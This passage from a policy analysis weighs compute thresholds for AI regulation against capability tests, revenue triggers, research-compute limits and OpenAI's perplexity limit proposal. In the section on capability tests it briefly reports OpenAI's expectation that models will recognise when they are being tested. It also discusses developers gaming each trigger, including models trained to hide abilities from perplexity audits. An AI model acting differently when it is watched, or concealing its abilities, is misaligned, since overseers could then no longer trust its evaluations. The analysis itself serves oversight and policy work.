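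GPT-5 is the clearest exception. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier model that GPT-5 outperformed. The improvement came from post-training, the stage after pretraining that includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. OpenAI could in principle have post-trained GPT-4.5 the same way, but post-training a very large model takes a lot of testing and high-quality data, and Anthropic's lead in coding left OpenAI little time. So GPT-5 doesn't show that more training compute had stopped helping, and Epoch AI expected OpenAI to use more for GPT-6.

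OpenAI's data support the same conclusion. In November 2026 it published the loss, which it calls log-perplexity, of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Over the same period, METR's time horizon rose about 90-fold, from 4 minutes to about 6 hours. On this reading, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came after pretraining.

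The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the flat stretch is partly an artefact of measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The new one has about twice as many different tokens, so it tends to cut text into fewer, longer pieces, each harder to predict. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the later models look worse than they are. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the shape of the curve, but notes that the test sample is small.

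METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration. Compute growing at its usual rate could still have produced much of the underlying progress, with something else accounting for the extra speed.

Pretraining then became important again. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* attributes the change mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and to a lesser extent to automation. The steeper line covers less than a year, and OpenAI does not say how much of the improvement came from compute rather than better methods.

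Outsiders can't settle that question, because no closed frontier model of 2026 appears to have a public estimate of its training compute. The newest entries on Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP date from mid-2025. METR saw Anthropic's figures in confidence, and OpenAI published its losses without the compute behind them. Anyone can estimate the compute of an open model whose developer discloses its active parameters and training tokens, but such models are only part of the frontier.

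### How agents improve while the count barely moves

Reinforcement learning can add a lot of agentic skill while adding little to the total, as long as it starts small. Suppose a developer spends 5 × 10^25 FLOP on pretraining and then multiplies its reinforcement learning by ten with each new model:

| Reinforcement learning | Share of pretraining | Total | Rise in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^23 | 1% | 5.05 × 10^25 | – |
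| 5 × 10^24 | 10% | 5.5 × 10^25 | 9% |
| 5 × 10^25 | 100% | 10^26 | 82% |
| 5 × 10^26 | 1,000% | 5.5 × 10^26 | 450% |

The first tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute barely changes the model's total training compute, while the second takes it to California's threshold. Once reinforcement learning reaches roughly a tenth of pretraining compute, scaling it up further raises the total noticeably and is no longer cheap. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, may already have used nearly as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. If the rapid progress since 2024 came mainly from reinforcement learning catching up with pretraining, progress should slow once it has caught up. The Epoch index shows no such slowdown so far, but renewed progress in pretraining could be hiding one.

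Training compute figures don't include inference compute or account for the harness. GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% on ARC-AGI-3 with one combination of effort and harness and 98.6% with another, although the weights, and therefore the training compute, were the same.

These routes are hard to separate. Epoch AI found that progress on three capability measures was best described by a one-off jump for reasoning models, followed by a trend two to three times as fast as that of other models. Within a few months, developers had scaled up inference compute, used more reinforcement learning and trained models to write out their reasoning. A fourth measure, based on WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration.

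In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much all the routes outside pretraining contribute together. He compared open reasoning models whose base models (the models after pretraining) had the same perplexity. Their scores on the Epoch index rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. The result was similar whether he measured perplexity on code, web text or other material. About half of recent progress in open models thus came from something other than better prediction. Ivanov isn't sure that this holds for closed models.

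### The falling cost of a fixed capability

Better training methods also weaken a fixed threshold, because they let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need 10^25 FLOP after ln 10 / ln *g* years.

A widely used estimate, based on language models released from 2012 to 2023, is that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Its 95% interval runs from 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to a yearly factor between 5.3 and 1.8. The table covers slightly more than that range:

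| Yearly factor | Compute halves every | 10^26 falls to 10^25 after | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 14 months | 3.9 years | 3.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 7.6 months | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6 | 4.6 months | 1.3 years | 2.8 × 10^24 |

At the fastest rate, a developer could within two years match a model just above California's compute threshold while staying well below the European one. The old estimate may also be too low for 2026. Mowshowitz quotes a METR staff member who considers gains in compute efficiency a very large part of the acceleration in AI research.

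A single yearly factor can mislead because some improvements help much more at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A new design might save 10% of the compute on a run of 10^20 FLOP but make a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. A small developer who copied the design would gain much less than a large one, so capabilities may reach small training runs more slowly than the table suggests. Davidson thinks the effect is modest for companies that measure their progress every few months, because the scale of their runs changes little in that time.

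The cost of running a model that reaches a fixed benchmark score falls even faster, by 47% a quarter according to Benaich. That drop reflects newer models as well as cheaper computing, so it does not measure training efficiency.

Falling inference prices do affect how long high costs keep a capability out of reach. Suppose a model trained with 10^25 FLOP can match one trained with 10^26 if it gets 100 times as much inference compute per task. (The figure of 100 is invented, and the real ratio differs between tasks.) Few customers would pay 100 times the price today. If prices keep falling at the same rate, in about 1.8 years the same result would cost what a single ordinary run costs now.

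### The case against thresholds, and the reply

Sara Hooker doubts that training compute tracks risk, because smaller models with better data and training overtake larger, older ones, and much of the improvement comes after pretraining. A compute threshold written into law therefore reflects the methods in use when legislators chose it. GPT-5 supports her case, since a threshold set between its training compute and that of GPT-4.5 would have covered GPT-4.5 but not the more capable GPT-5.

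Caputo (January 2025) argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws then being prepared in several jurisdictions largely assumed that capability comes from larger pretraining runs, while growing evidence suggested that this approach might be "hitting a wall". OpenAI's figures support him on this point for 2025 but not for 2026, when its pretraining improved faster than at any time since GPT-3.5. His wider concern, that companies can also gain capability from reasoning at run time, still applies.

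Ord argues that if developers get more of a model's ability from inference (run-time) compute, training compute captures less of that ability. The same model can be harmless in the hands of a user with a small budget and dangerous in the hands of a government that can spend thousands of times as much per task. He also thinks inference has driven much of recent progress. Such gains would be harder to sustain than gains from training, because a developer pays for training once, while somebody has to pay for inference every time the model runs.

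Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* takes the opposite view on sustainability. A reader's comment on the post suggests comparing how fast inference costs and time horizons double. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year. If the cost of a task at the horizon doubles every three months, it grows 16-fold in that year, so the agent's cost per hour of human work replaced doubles. If the cost of the task doubles only every six months, the cost per hour halves. In the first case, agents would eventually become too expensive to use for tasks at the horizon, while in the second the gains could continue.

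Defenders of thresholds can accept most of this. Heim and Koessler want to use compute only to select models for closer study, and a filter can tolerate some errors. A harmless model above the threshold means some extra paperwork and testing for its developer. Missing a dangerous model is more serious, because nobody might examine it. This defense is therefore stronger for a threshold set well below the frontier, such as Europe's, than for 10^26.

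The European Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk. The criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act suit agents well because, besides compute and benchmark results, they include a model's level of autonomy, the tools it has access to and the number of its users. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a model. But the developer of a model below the threshold has no duty to notify anyone, so the power depends on somebody noticing the model, probably after release. California's law defines a frontier model by compute alone and includes no equivalent power to cover a capable model trained with less.

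### What other measures would catch

Regulators could use something else as the trigger, or add it to compute. Each option covers some of what a compute threshold misses, and a developer could game each in its own way:

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Tested abilities, whatever produced them | Abilities nobody tests for; models still in training | Test with a weak harness or at low effort |
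| Revenue or spending | Large companies, whatever their methods | Capable developers with small budgets or little income | Move income or costs to another company |
| Limits on research compute | Training runs and the experiments behind better methods | New ideas and harness work that need little compute | Label research as service to customers |
| Pretraining perplexity | Better pretraining, from compute or methods | Reasoning, reinforcement learning, tools, harnesses | Make a model's measured predictions worse than its real ability |

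Capability tests come closest to measuring what regulators care about, but their results depend on the setup. Given the scores above, a company could truthfully report either 17.5% or 98.6% for the same model. A law would have to specify the harness and the effort level, or require the best result the developer can obtain. OpenAI also expects models to become better at recognising when they are being tested, which would make good behaviour in a test less informative. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic prefers capability evaluations to perplexity but has not named a specific measure.

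Revenue is easy to verify from accounts, and California's $500 million threshold includes the revenue of affiliated companies, so a developer can't avoid it by setting up a subsidiary. But revenue lags behind capability, so a start-up could train a leading model before it sells anything. A high-revenue company with a weak model would also be treated the same as one with a strong model. The $100 million spending test that New York dropped would have covered the start-up, provided it counted spending on reinforcement learning and experiments as well as the final run.

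Limits on research compute go further than a reporting threshold because they are meant to slow development. Benaich notes that policy proposals now distinguish research on capabilities from serving existing customers. Under such a limit, a company might have to shift some of its chips from research to serving customers. An inspector would struggle to tell the two uses apart, because a model attempts tasks during reinforcement learning in much the same way as it does for a customer. The company could also easily reverse the shift, and if it moved all its chips back to research, it could quickly make up for the delay.

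### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes that developers agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not go beyond a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, as shown by a concrete milestone such as a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next:

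| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: useful written reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Further "transformative capabilities", not yet known |

The probabilities are calculated assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms. Going from a model at 0.76 to one at 0.70 would take about five months at the rate since February 2026, compared with 2.7 years at the earlier rate.

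The measure would register both more compute and better pretraining methods, even before post-training begins, so it could catch models that stay under a compute threshold because they were trained more efficiently. However, OpenAI concedes that it doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which score. Nobody knows its floor either, the *E* of the scaling formula. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 closes 38% of the remaining distance if the floor is 0.60, but only 13% if it is 0.30.

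Pretraining metrics are also hard to compare across companies. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that no figures from other developers are available. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word, so their figures would need conversion. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 960. If one tokenizer cuts the passage into 1,200 tokens and the other into 1,400, the losses per token are 0.80 and 0.69. A limit on loss per token would stop the second developer first, even though its model predicts no better. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this distortion, and all developers could use the same test texts.

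Deliberate distortion of the perplexity score is harder to prevent. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every token containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite, although it could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice this, but a company might also choose training data that worsen the score in a way that is hard to undo, or train for something other than predicting the next token. To detect this, auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities.

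A cap on pretraining compute would also leave developers other ways to improve their models. If Ivanov's estimate held for closed models, the cap would slow progress on the Epoch index from 14 points a year to about 7. Developers would probably respond by putting more effort into post-training. Larsen and colleagues, who belong to the group behind *AI 2027*, think it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing base models into a superhuman AI researcher. That system could probably build stronger ones despite the cap.

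They still favour the proposal, because it would slow progress for a time and companies could add further limits later. They worry most that researchers would keep discovering better pretraining methods while the cap kept those methods out of use. If the cap were lifted or broken, a company could apply all of them at once, and so could anyone who had stolen them. They would therefore also restrict research on pretraining methods, which would require inspectors to monitor a company's experiments as well as its finished models.
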